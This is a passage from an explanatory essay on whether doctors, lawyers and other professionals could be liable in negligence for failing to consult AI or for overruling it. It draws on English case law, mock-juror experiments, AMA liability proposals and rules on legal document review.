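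### More accurate than whom, and for whom?

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law, an AI's greater average accuracy does not by itself create a duty to use it. One of her reasons is that accuracy in a trial may not carry over to a hospital. She cites research in which hospital prediction models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. She attributes this to training on historical records, which leaves models weak on unusual patients. The British mammogram study is a milder example, since its researchers had to reset the software's threshold for new images.

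That software also shows how hard it is to say that an AI "makes fewer errors". It found more cancers than the first human reader but correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women, so it does not meet the definition Froomkin and colleagues use. They accept that a court might still call such a system superior. The court would then have to decide how many needless recalls to accept for each extra cancer found, and it couldn't decide that from accuracy figures alone.

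Berz's main objection is that an AI that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than a particular doctor. In her view, someone who accuses a clinician of negligently refusing to defer to the AI would have to show that its superiority was decisive for that patient and that doctor, which is rarely possible.

The part about the doctor is less persuasive than it seems. The standard of care is objective, as Berz explains, so the argument doesn't help a radiologist who reads scans poorly. It helps one who is better than the AI, but she would need a record that proves it, and few have one. The part about the patient could apply equally to drugs, which doctors prescribe because of average results in trials. Nobody thinks that careless unless there is reason to believe that the patient differs from the people in the trial. Berz replies that drugs have passed clear tests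 of safety and efficacy, whereas the approval marks on AI devices give doctors no comparable assurance. If that is the difference, her objection is to the quality of the evidence about AI, and better trials could remove it.

Her point about minorities would still hold with better trials, because average accuracy can improve while a small group does worse. Suppose that doctors diagnose 90% of all patients correctly.

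| Patients | Doctors right | AI right | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 from the majority group | 8,100 (90%) | 8,550 (95%) | +450 |
| 1,000 from a minority group | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) | −100 |
| All 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 9,350 (93.5%) | +350 |

Berz objects to a duty that would sacrifice the few for the many in this way. A hospital could avoid the harm by using the AI only for the majority, and the duty could be limited to them too, but only if somebody has measured the AI's accuracy for each group separately. Berz adds that if an AI is known to be less reliable for a patient's group, the doctor may have to say so before the patient consents to its use. If nobody has tested it on that group, the duty to tell the patient is less clear, which seems to reward the failure to test. She answers that using an AI on a group for which nobody has validated it may itself be negligent.

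The same arithmetic can also favour using the AI. If doctors are worse than the AI at diagnosing patients from a minority, the patients who lose most when it isn't used are in that minority.

Froomkin and colleagues assume that an AI system is expensive to build but that each extra diagnosis is cheap. Berz points out how much work is needed between building a system and using it for diagnosis. The NHS lists 29 compliance steps for introducing AI and describes 20 of them as legally necessary. A single radiologist can't carry out those steps, which is a further reason for a patient to sue the hospital instead of her.

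### Endorsement before obligation

Berz sets three conditions for a duty to use AI. A regulator must have approved the device, since a doctor can hardly be obliged to use one she may not lawfully use. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technology for the NHS, must have endorsed the device. The developers must have explained its intended scope, the origin of its training data and its limitations well enough for doctors to judge when to use it.

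If all three conditions hold, Berz would expect a doctor to use the tool or explain why she did not. The doctor could say that the tool was unavailable, that the patient fell outside the cases it was designed for, that he refused after a proper explanation, or that evidence showed the training data were biased or did not match her patients. General unease or a few bad experiences would not be enough. English courts already treat departures from clinical guidelines in this way. The patient still has to prove negligence, but a doctor who gives no explanation risks the court inferring negligence.

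These conditions have a practical advantage, because NICE can evaluate a neural network, which a single doctor can't, and it also considers cost. It published guidance on stroke software in 2024. But endorsement can't be necessary in English law, because under *Bolitho* a court can reject an illogical practice even without guidance. Berz accepts that professional custom may later replace formal endorsement. Her framework is better read as a proposal for when courts should normally find a duty. The proposal is cautious, since NICE may take years to evaluate software that its developer updates every few months.

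One reply to the demand for transparency is that human judgment is opaque too. Froomkin and colleagues note that engineers can trace every computation in a neural network and run it again to get the same result, although they can seldom extract a short reason for it. People readily give reasons for their judgments, but the reasons may be inaccurate, and nobody can trace how the judgments were reached. If a court listens to a radiologist who says that a shadow looked benign, it seems odd to disregard a program with a documented error rate because it can't give a similar reason.

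Berz thinks that giving reasons is central to professional accountability. An expert witness can test a radiologist's stated reason against what competent colleagues would accept, even if that reason isn't what led to her decision. But this is a reason to require the radiologist herself to justify her decision, which she could do by citing the AI's record on similar patients, much as she might cite a blood test whose chemistry she couldn't describe. This weakens the argument that doctors should have to consult an AI only if it explains each output. It doesn't weaken the argument for requiring information about the AI's scope and limitations, because without that information she can't tell whether her patient resembles those on whom researchers tested the AI.

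### Consulting is not following

The premise that a reasonable professional "uses the more accurate method" can mean that she considers the AI's reading alongside her own, as a duty to consult requires. It can also mean that she replaces her reading with the AI's whenever the two disagree, as a duty to follow requires.

A professional can have a duty to consult an AI even when deferring to it would be a mistake. Suppose 100 patients have a tumour. A radiologist would find 80 and the AI 70, and their errors are independent, so the AI would find 14 of the 20 she misses. If she looks again wherever the AI raises a flag, and recognises the tumours it has marked, together they find 94. If she always adopts the AI's answer, they find only 70, because she drops 24 tumours she had found herself. If there are few false alarms, a competent radiologist should therefore consult this AI but not defer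 to it. Superior accuracy can't be the basis for this duty, because the AI is less accurate than she is.

Berz sets separate conditions for a duty to arise. Using the AI must be lawful and suitable for the patient, an authoritative body must have endorsed reliance on it, and the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why it produced the output. Even then, Berz writes only that a doctor may have to engage with a high-confidence recommendation and question it where appropriate. A doctor who departs from the recommendation must give a clinical explanation, but departing from it is not in itself negligent.

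The condition about understanding the output is the weak one. Berz suggests tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, or the patient's features that raised the score. Such explanations have a poor record of helping people spot wrong advice, and she acknowledges that they may overwhelm doctors. She also proposes a warning that the patient falls outside the range of the training data, which seems more useful because it would show doctors when the AI's average record is a bad guide.

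A duty to consult AI may achieve little without a duty to respond to its output. Access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores in the 2024 trial, so a duty they could satisfy by opening the program would probably do little for patients. Requiring physicians to give a reason whenever they depart from the output would demand more of them, and a radiologist could still reject a flag because she knows the shadow is a scar.

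### Proving that the AI would have helped

Even if a court finds a radiologist negligent for not consulting an AI, the patient must still show that, more likely than not, the AI would have flagged his tumour, somebody would have acted on the flag, and earlier treatment would have prevented the harm. According to Clyde & Co, the Taskforce's statement applies the ordinary rules of causation here. The firm expects difficulty where nobody can reproduce the output the AI would have given.

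The radiologist might testify that she would have dismissed the flag. The doctor in *Bolitho* made a similar claim. Under *Bolitho*, the patient succeeds on this point if the court finds that the radiologist would have acted on the flag, or that dismissing it would have been negligent because no responsible body of radiologists would have done so.

The remaining question is what the AI would have flagged. Suppose competent radiologists missed tumours in 100 patients, at hospitals that negligently left an AI tool unused. Each patient lost £100,000, all of which earlier detection would have prevented. The only evidence is the average share of missed tumours that the tool catches.

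| | Tool catches 60% | Tool catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom the tool would have helped | 60 | 40 |
| Loss caused by leaving it unused | £6 million | £4 million |
| Patients who win on the average alone | 100 | 0 |
| Damages | £10 million | £0 |
| Patients who win if the court learns what the tool would have flagged | 60 | 40 |

With the 60% tool, every patient can show that the tool would probably have caught their tumour, so all 100 receive full compensation, including 40 whose harm the tool would not have prevented. With the 40% tool, no patient can show this, and the hospitals pay nothing for £4 million of harm. A tool that catches 40% of missed cancers could easily be worth its price, so working without it might be a clear breach for which no patient could sue successfully.

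The dividing line is the same as a doubling of risk. If a tool catches a share $c$ of missed tumours, leaving it unused multiplies the risk of a miss by

$$\frac{1}{1-c}.$$

This is 2.5 for the 60% tool, about 1.7 for the 40% tool, and exactly 2 when $c$ is 50%. Berz notes that an English court considered a doubling of risk as a possible test of causation in *XYZ Ltd v Schering Health Care Ltd* (2002), a case about oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury. She also stresses how reluctant judges are to decide individual cases on population figures. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), Lord Phillips found statistics on asbestos exposure an unsatisfactory basis for deciding causation while medical science could not explain how the cancer arose. So even a patient whose claim concerns the 60% tool could still lose.

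A patient could strengthen his claim with better evidence about his own tumour. If a third of missed tumours are large, and the tool catches 80% of those and 20% of the rest, it catches 40% overall, but a patient whose missed tumour was large can show an 80% chance that the tool would have caught it. The best evidence would come from running the tool on the original scan. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that this will be easy, since a claimant would need a perfect snapshot of the data on which the system could have relied at the time. But they observe that developers usually train a system, release it in a fixed form and update it later. If the supplier has kept the version that was on sale when the radiologist read the scan, an expert could run that version on the scan. A later version wouldn't be a fair test, because it may be more accurate or may have trained on this patient's images. With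 a chatbot, the result would also depend on what the doctor would have typed, and the same question can produce different answers.

A court may sometimes draw conclusions from missing evidence. Berz cites *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), in which an employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise measurements, so the court took a more favourable view of the worker's evidence. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a missing call log did not count against the defendant, who had no duty to keep it. She applies these cases mainly to hospitals that use an AI and fail to save its outputs. They are less relevant where the hospital never used an AI, because there was no output to save. A hospital that had wrongly deleted the scan itself would be in a weaker position.

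Other ways around the 50% line are limited. Clyde & Co report that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why a claimant could not rely on "material contribution to damage", which means proving that the breach made a real contribution to the harm, rather than that the harm would not have happened without it. That might help if a delay was one of several things that worsened an illness. The claimant would still need proof about the AI, because leaving a tool unused contributes nothing to the harm if the tool would also have missed the tumour. Berz notes that English courts accept an increase in risk as enough only in exceptional cases.

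The patient cannot claim for the lost chance itself either. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a general practitioner wrongly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving disease-free for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment, and the majority refused to compensate him for the reduced chance. A patient whose tumour the 40% tool might have caught is in much the same position. Courts in some American states compensate lost chances of survival, so the duty Froomkin and colleagues predict would be easier to enforce there.

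Each uncertain step also lowers the chance that using the tool would have prevented the harm. If the tool had a 60% chance of flagging the tumour, the radiologist a 90% chance of acting on the flag and the treatment an 80% chance of working, the chance of all three is about 43% (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8). English judges usually decide such facts one at a time and treat whatever is more likely than not as certain. On that approach the patient wins, although the harm would probably have happened anyway.

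Claims against solicitors can turn out differently. If a solicitor's negligence deprives a client of a lawsuit that had a 40% chance of success, an English court can award roughly 40% of what the client would have won. The client would presumably still have to prove that an AI search would have found the missing document. If the client proves this, uncertainty about how the judge would have decided reduces the damages but does not defeat the claim.

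## Are professionals who overrule an AI more likely to be held liable?

A patient who sues because a radiologist never consulted an AI has to prove what the AI would have flagged. If the radiologist consulted it and dismissed its flag, the patient's lawyer already has that proof. Overruling an AI could therefore leave a professional in a worse legal position than never consulting it. Researchers have tested this mainly on American adults, because juries usually decide malpractice trials in the United States.

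### The chemotherapy experiments

Legal scholars at first worried that doctors could be held liable for following an AI's advice. Courts have traditionally protected doctors who follow standard care, so accepting unusual advice from an AI seemed risky. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes scholars who concluded that the legally safest use of medical AI was to confirm what doctors already meant to do.

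Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this worry in March 2020 in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to suggest drug doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision. The researchers excluded about a third of the respondents, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356.

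In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023 and with German physicians in 2023–24. They added the physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

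| Who rated the decision | Standard dose, AI had recommended it | Standard dose, AI had advised the unusual one | Unusual dose, AI had recommended it | Unusual dose, AI had advised the standard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

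In both American samples, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by the same amount whichever dose she gave, 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023. Giving the standard dose raised it by less, 0.68 and 0.29 points. In 2023, doctors who overruled the AI to give the standard dose scored about as well as those who followed it and gave the unusual dose (5.03 against 5.16). All four groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose and gave the unusual one.

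The pattern kept the same shape, and Tacconelli and colleagues stress that it lasted, but the effect of the AI's support shrank by about two-thirds between the American surveys. The surveys recruited people through different companies and worded the question slightly differently, so the drop doesn't prove that Americans now trust AI less.

The German physicians were more lenient than the laypeople in every version. They are the best guide to an English case, where a judge decides without a jury after hearing expert witnesses. When the doctor gave the standard dose, the physicians rated her only 0.24 points lower if the AI had advised against it, a difference that could be due to chance.

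### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, which *NEJM AI* published in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues collected judgments that are closer to verdicts than ratings of reasonableness are. They asked 1,334 American adults (a figure from 2 Minute Medicine) to judge invented lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

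When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios report of 23 November. Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein also warned, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that missing something the AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

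Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when the researchers told them the AI's error rate. One such rate is the *false discovery rate*, the share of the AI's flags that are wrong, and it can be surprisingly high. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a brain bleed, and that the software flags 19 of them along with 5% of the other 980. Of its 68 flags, 49 (72%) are false, so a radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right about most of them.

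A juror, though, sees only one of the 19 patients whose flag was correct. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote of ordinary cases that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and do not easily forgive a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI's flag is worse for the radiologist who overruled it, because it points out the abnormality before the harm happens. The AI's error rate doesn't clear her completely either, since a 28% chance of a brain bleed is a good reason to look again.

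*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Bernstein and colleagues, *Nature Health*, March 2026) reports a later experiment in which how carefully the radiologist looked made a large difference. The 282 participants read about a case in which an AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist saw none, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that left him with brain damage. Half read that she had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result in front of her, and the others read that she had looked at it first without the AI and then again with it.

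The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, with the same flag on her screen. After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two readings. The 22-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 points, so chance is a poor explanation.

The two versions differ in how many times she looked and in whether she formed a view before the AI could influence it, so the experiment can't show which of these the jurors valued. According to AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. The order that jurors prefer is not clearly more accurate either. In the American trial of a customised GPT-4, clinicians who answered before the AI scored no better than those who saw its answer first.

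### Mock jurors and real courts

The participants in these experiments judged alone, online, from a short written story. Real jurors watch the doctor testify, hear experts on each side, and deliberate. Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors might defer to whichever expert favours the AI, but nobody in their study heard an expert. Deliberation could weaken the effect of a flag if one juror explains false alarms, or strengthen it if the first juror to speak says the computer got it right.

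Most disputes also end before they reach a jury, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes for radiology. The experiments still matter, because lawyers base settlements partly on what a jury would probably do. A patient whose radiologist dismissed an AI's flag on a scan can probably negotiate a larger settlement.

The stories all begin with a patient who has already come to harm, so they measure only the chance of losing once that has happened. A doctor's overall risk also depends on how often harm happens. Suppose that following an AI's advice on a treatment would harm 10% of patients like hers, and that overruling it would harm 5%. If injured patients win 60% of cases against doctors who followed the AI and 75% against doctors who overruled it, and all of them sue, the chance of being held liable is

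$$0.10 \times 0.60 = 6\% \quad\text{if she follows it, and}\quad 0.05 \times 0.75 = 3.75\% \quad\text{if she overrules it.}$$

With these invented win rates, overruling the AI is legally safer whenever it cuts the chance of harm by more than a fifth. A doctor with good reason to think the AI is wrong is therefore usually safer overruling it, even if she would find it harder to defend herself afterwards.

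There are few court decisions to check this against. Experts told Bettelheim that few precedents exist on how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology, and Tacconelli and colleagues give the shortage of real cases as a reason for running simulations. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes one relevant case, a wrongful-death suit in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left the final medical decision to doctors. The outcome depended on that contract, not on a doctor having overruled the software.

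### Accepting flags to be safe

Doctors respond to what they expect juries to do, so reports of these experiments may change practice even if real juries behave differently. The arithmetic above gives good doctors some reason to overrule an AI because both treatments could cause harm. A radiologist facing an AI's flag has an easier option, which is to order another scan. Patients hardly ever sue over an extra scan, and somebody else pays for it. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of *defensive medicine*, which protects the doctor from a lawsuit more than it helps the patient.

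In the German breast-screening study, about four in five of the alerts that radiologists accepted were false alarms. The radiologists rejected another 1,156 alerts. If fear of lawsuits had made them accept those too, up to 1,156 more women would have faced further review. A few might have learned of a cancer sooner, but the rest would have had unnecessary worry and perhaps unnecessary tests.

A radiologist who never dismisses a flag can't correct the AI's false alarms, and correcting them is one of the main ways she could make the pair more accurate than the software alone. When the software calls a scan normal, agreeing with it protects her in front of a jury, so she has less legal reason to search hard for something it missed. Automation bias already makes such misses more likely.

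A doctor could also avoid this problem by not consulting AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that modelling by the business analytics researcher Tinglong Dai and his colleagues found that doctors are less likely to consult AI when they are unsure of the best treatment. A plausible reason is that an unsure doctor is most likely to receive an answer that differs from her own, and that answer then becomes evidence. A duty to consult AI would remove this option, so it would matter more how the law treats a doctor who consults AI and disagrees with it.

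### Who should pay

Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Phillips (2026) reports that Medical Protection, a body that defends doctors in Britain, worries that they will become a "liability sink". Doctors could face claims for rejecting good AI advice or for following bad advice, although they have little control over the software.

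The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, has proposed moving much of this risk away from doctors. Its framework, published in October 2026, divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make one party pay for another's liability.

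The AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November. The policy it adopted, as Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* describe it, calls for laws under which:

- doctors would not be liable for choosing not to use an AI tool or for declining its recommendation;
- doctors who used a product as intended would not be liable if it injured a patient, and the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would answer for defects;
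- hospitals, health systems and others that require the use of a particular product would answer for the harmful errors that result;
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The policy commits the AMA to lobby and does not bind any court.

Making hospitals pay when they require doctors to use a tool is the easiest part to justify, because the hospital chose the software and the doctor could not refuse it. American law already gives some support for this. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) explain that a health system can be liable for failing to vet doctors, and that courts might extend this to software. Their example is a blood-pressure algorithm that was trained on data from young, healthy people and then used on a hospital's elderly patients. A single doctor would struggle to detect this, but the hospital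 could have asked about the training data before buying the algorithm. A hospital might also be liable for failing to adopt a useful tool, so refusing to buy anything would not remove its risk.

*Developers.* American courts have treated software developers inconsistently. Maliha and colleagues describe one court that dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient could not show how its failure had caused his injuries. Another court approved an award against a developer whose software had made a catheter keep burning heart tissue. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. Phillips notes that the Act covers AI built into a smart fridge, but that courts have not treated standalone software as a product.

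The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. A patient has to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can't use a contract to escape its liability to the injured person, so a licence like the one in Alabama would not protect it.

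A wrong answer does not by itself make software defective, though, because even a good diagnostic system makes some errors. *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps*, a 2023 analysis of earlier proposals, describes a hypothetical case in which an opaque system wrongly predicts where a patient's cancer began. The doctor could not have known about the error, so she was not at fault. If a human pathologist had carelessly made the same error, the patient could have sued. The new directive does not close this gap unless the patient can show that the software was defective.

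Some proposals would treat the AI company more like the doctor. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has written a model bill that lets states license a company to diagnose and prescribe through AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that the bill recognises a provider–patient relationship between the company and patients who rely on the service, which suggests that the company would owe them a duty of care. Idaho and Iowa did not pass earlier versions. Maliha and colleagues also discuss no-fault funds, which could charge a fee for each patient an algorithm affects and compensate injured patients without deciding who made the mistake. Florida has such a scheme for birth injuries, but technical disputes over which claims it covers have led to duplicate lawsuits.

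*Doctors.* The main objection to shielding doctors from liability is that it weakens their reason to check the AI. Maliha and colleagues favor some liability for everyone involved because it promotes safety. The AMA could reply that punishing doctors for outputs they can't verify serves no purpose. The shield's reach would depend largely on what "as intended" means in the eventual laws. If the manufacturer's instructions require a doctor to review every output, a doctor who approved outputs without reading them did not use the product as intended and would lose the shield.

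Protection for doctors who decline the AI's advice is harder to defend. In Bernstein's experiments the software worked, so its developer did nothing wrong and the hospital's tool did not cause the error. If the law gave the radiologist complete immunity, the patient with the brain bleed would have nobody to sue, even if the radiologist had dismissed the AI's flag without looking at the scan. Froomkin and colleagues propose holding doctors liable for overruling an AI only when they are grossly negligent, which would at least let the patient sue in that case.

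Legislators could instead forbid jurors to treat the flag as evidence of negligence, so that the radiologist would be judged as if she had worked without AI. That seems too generous, since a competent radiologist looks harder at a scan after a flag. Telling jurors how often the AI raises false alarms, and what she did when she saw the flag, would address the unfairness more directly. In Bernstein's experiments, jurors were more lenient when they knew the error rate and when the radiologist had read the scan twice. Courts could allow this evidence under existing rules if suppliers disclosed their AI's error rates, as the AMA wants the law to require.

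## Which professions are closest to a duty to consult AI?

The American Medical Association wants the law to protect doctors who decline an AI's advice. Doctors need that protection only where a court might otherwise find them negligent, and that risk is much greater in some kinds of work than in others. A claim against a professional for not consulting AI is strongest when a tool has a proven benefit, most competent colleagues already use it, a professional or public body has endorsed it, and the claimant can prove that not using it caused them harm.

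No kind of work in the table meets all four conditions. Document review in large lawsuits comes closest, and stroke imaging comes closer than most of medicine.

| Work | Proven benefit | Wide adoption | Endorsement | Provable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading stroke scans | Limited evidence of faster treatment | Yes, in the NHS | NICE permits three products | Difficult |
| Reviewing documents in large lawsuits | Good evidence | Common in big cases | An English court form asks why parties don't use it | Easiest, as extra cost |
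| Legal research and drafting | Faster work, some invented citations | Growing fast | Lawyers should consider it | Sometimes |
| Auditing accounts | Plausible, seldom measured | Mostly large firms | Standards permit it | Possible, as ledgers survive |
| Directing a company | Unknown | Unclear | None specific to AI | Rarely |
| Choosing military targets | Disputed | Some armed forces | None specific to AI | Hardly ever |

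### Doctors

When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, doctors may dissolve it with drugs or pull it out through a catheter (thrombectomy). Both treatments work better the sooner they start. Software can help by marking signs of a stroke on a CT scan and sending the images to specialists at another hospital. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024) lets NHS hospitals use three products (e-Stroke, RapidAI and Viz) while researchers gather more evidence, and restricts ten others to research. NICE added Viz only once the product had a high enough class of CE mark, a safety certification.

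Hospitals may use the software only if a healthcare professional reviews every scan, and they should keep their previous reporting procedures. NICE found no acceptable study of how accurately professionals read scans with the software's help, and it advises professionals to be cautious about changing their findings because of the software. Some studies suggest that patients got treatment faster or more often after hospitals introduced the three products, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the software.

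A radiologist who reads a stroke scan without the software therefore does not go against NICE's guidance. Yet NICE notes that the NHS already uses the software widely, so hospitals have adopted it before the evidence supported it. A patient's expert could testify that few stroke units still work without it. The hospital's expert could reply that nobody has shown it makes readings more accurate, which is the kind of logical reason *Bolitho* requires.

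The patient would also struggle to prove a loss. *Endovascular thrombectomy after large-vessel ischaemic stroke* (Goyal, Menon, van Zwam and colleagues, 2016) pooled five trials and found that 46% of patients who had a thrombectomy could live independently after 90 days, against 26.5% of those who did not. If a hospital without the software failed to spot a clot in time to remove it, removal would have raised an average patient's chance of independence by about 20 points, but only to below 50%, so his claim would probably fail as Malcolm Gregg's did. A patient whose scan showed little damage on arrival would have had better odds, and so would have a better claim.

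Elsewhere in radiology, official bodies have been more cautious. In 2023, NICE said that AI software should be used only in research for chest X-rays of people whose general practitioners suspected lung cancer, so a department that did not use it was following national advice. In 2025, the British government announced a trial of AI in breast screening with nearly 700,000 women. A service that keeps two human readers while it waits for the results can hardly be called careless.

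Radiology societies mainly give guidance on how departments use AI. In January 2024, five of them, including the American College of Radiology and the European Society of Radiology, published joint advice on developing, buying, installing and monitoring AI tools. They want departments to test a tool on their own patients and watch for a decline in its performance, but they do not require anyone to buy one.

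### Lawyers

American lawyers have received the clearest hint of a future duty. In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association, whose model rules most states adapt, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The committee found it conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use such tools to complete certain tasks competently. Until then, it expects them to know enough about the tools relevant to their work to make an informed choice. This is a duty to consider AI, so a lawyer who makes an informed decision not to use it has complied.

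Most of the opinion concerns the risks of using AI. Lawyers must check its output as closely as the tool and the task require, and must get a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a system that learns from what users enter. If AI cuts a day's drafting to an hour, a lawyer who charges by time may bill only for the hour. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities make the binding rules.

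There is some evidence that AI helps with legal work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with a reasoning model, with a tool linked to a legal database, or without AI. Both kinds of AI improved the quality and speed of the work on most tasks. The reasoning model introduced some invented material, but students with the database tool produced about as much as students without AI. Experienced lawyers might gain less than students do.

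Lawyers have adopted AI quickly. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, described lawyers as generally in denial about AI's value a year earlier and now "piling into" it. Snape (2026) reports in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that 69% of legal professionals say they use generative AI for work, up from 31% a year before. That figure includes people who only use it to polish emails, so it doesn't show that 69% would use it to research a client's case.

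Vos has argued for years that lawyers will become liable for ignoring AI. In March 2024, he expected that lawyers in some fields might be unable to show reasonable skill and diligence without the new tools, according to the Law Gazette. Legal Futures' *It will soon be negligent not to use AI* quotes him describing liability for not using AI as "a day that's coming soon". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls at the LawtechUK Generative AI Event* records that in February 2025 he announced the Taskforce's work and predicted that claims over using AI, and over failing to use it, would become one of the biggest fields of legal activity. By June 2026, he thought ignoring AI was "not really an option for anyone in the litigation business", the Law Gazette reported.

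Vos's argument is partly economic. He told the negligence barristers in 2024 that he could not see clients paying for junior lawyers to check documents that a machine could check for nothing. He may be right about what clients will buy, but charging more than competitors does not make a solicitor negligent, at least if she has told the client about cheaper options. Vos also stressed that lawyers could not yet trust AI's output without redoing the work. His speeches have no legal force, and because he chairs the Taskforce, they and its Legal Statement should not be counted as independent endorsements.

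Practising lawyers are more guarded. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI?* (2026), a note from an English law firm, concludes that professionals will not generally have to use AI for now. The firm would look at whether AI would have materially improved quality, speed or cost, or reduced the risk of error. Perrault (2026), a solicitor, thinks responsible adoption of AI may become part of competent practice.

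#### Costs rulings and document review

Two Ontario judges mentioned AI in 2018 when deciding *costs*, the part of the winner's legal bill that the loser has to pay. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.*, a woman who had slipped in a bar lost against one of the defendants, whose lawyers claimed for about 80 hours of preparation for the hearing and $900 of legal research. Law Times' *Judge says AI could have been used* reports that Justice Alan Whitten considered 20 or 30 hours more appropriate, and was sure that AI would have cut the preparation time significantly. According to the Canadian Technology Law Association's *Nine Hundred Dollar legal research charge disallowed on costs motion* (2019), he disallowed the research charge, but mainly because he thought counsel should already have known the law.

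In *Drummond v. The Cadillac Fairview Corp. Ltd.*, the losing company objected to paying $1,323 for research on Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Canada Employment & Human Rights Law (2019) explains that Ontario judges disagreed about such charges because some regarded research tools as part of a lawyer's overheads. Justice Paul Perell allowed the charge. He called computer-assisted research a necessity of modern practice and thought further advances in AI should be encouraged.

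Neither judge was deciding whether a lawyer had been negligent, and Whitten's remark was only one of several reasons for cutting a bill he found excessive. Still, costs rulings could make a negligence claim easier. If a judge strikes 50 hours from a bill because software would have saved them, the client knows how much he can't recover from the other side. He could ask his own lawyer to cover that amount, without having to prove that AI would have won him the case.

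The same reasoning makes document review the part of legal practice most likely to carry a duty to consult AI. In large lawsuits, each side must search its files for documents that bear on the dispute. Lawyers label a sample, and software uses the labels to rank the rest. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*, compared human reviewers with two of the most successful computer-assisted teams in a research competition. On average, the computer-assisted teams found about 77% of the relevant documents and the human reviewers 59%. Comparing the best teams with ordinary reviewers favours the software, but the gap is large, and the computer-assisted teams had to read only a small fraction of the files.

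In England's Business and Property Courts, the standard disclosure form asks parties who decide against such software to explain why, particularly if they have more than 50,000 documents to review. A solicitor who never raised the subject with her client would therefore struggle to find a responsible body of colleagues who did the same, which may be why the Taskforce used this example. But the rule covers a well-understood kind of software and is not an endorsement of chatbots.

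#### Invented citations and insurance claims

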